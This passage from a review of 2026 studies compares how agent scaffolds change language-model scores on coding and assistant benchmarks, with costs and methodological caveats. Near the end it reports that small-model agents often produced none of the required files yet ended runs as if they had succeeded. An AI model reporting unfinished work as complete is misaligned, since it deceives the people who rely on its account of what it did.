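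Malena still has some scaffolding, a program that prompts it to continue whenever it stops. With GLM-5.2, its model calls cost $12.12 per run, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist, because it resends its growing history at every turn. But a day on the graphics processor cost at least $24, so AiScientist's saving would matter more in work that needs less computing.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of software-repair results, shows scores from different scaffolds converging as models improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But the Opus range covers fewer scaffolds and combines two model versions, so part of the narrowing may come from the selection of results.

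Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but found no consistent support for this. Five models attempted general-assistant tasks in a plain ReAct loop, in a team with a planner, an actor and a rater, and in a scaffold that wrote a plan before carrying it out. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, the largest gap for any model, compared with only 3 points on the easier tasks.

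The 28-point figure excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault, which mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. Counting those attempts as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had a different set of web tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found that whether a more elaborate scaffold helps weaker or stronger models more depends on the task. They ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, and in OpenCode, which has many more features. When the task was to fix reported bugs, OpenCode helped weaker models most. On larger and more open-ended programming tasks, it helped stronger models more, because weaker ones could not use the extra features reliably. They then added features to the simple scaffold one at a time. Structured tools and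 sub-agents designed for the task helped most consistently, while general-purpose sub-agents and compressing the agent's history could lower the score.

These studies may disagree partly because their models did different amounts of reasoning. Starace, and separately Hu and colleagues, switched off the models' extended reasoning, while Brilliantov and colleagues ran nearly all their agents at maximum reasoning effort. A model that can reason at length before acting may need a separate planner less. None of the three studies tested this directly by varying both the scaffold and the amount of reasoning.

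Chance explains some of the rest. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three coding scaffolds and also repeated runs with nothing changed. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome on about as many tasks as rerunning the same scaffold did. Some combinations of model and scaffold still differed by more than chance would explain, with OpenCode 8 to 9 points behind on one model and 14 points ahead on another.

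Small models can still gain a great deal from scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini, and with the best of these it outscored the larger GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had no scaffold, so the result shows that a scaffold can make up for a weaker model, but not how much GPT-5.4 would have gained from one. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five scaffolds. In 127 of 357 usable runs, the agent produced none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 runs ended as if nothing had gone wrong. For the smallest model, removing one rule that blocked repeated actions cut the average score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and Huang could not tell whether scaffolds matter less as models grow, because the trend changed depending on which scaffolds and models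 they included.

A scaffold's instructions on how to search or divide up work are therefore likely to become unnecessary first as models improve, while the access it gives to files, instruments and new data should stay useful.
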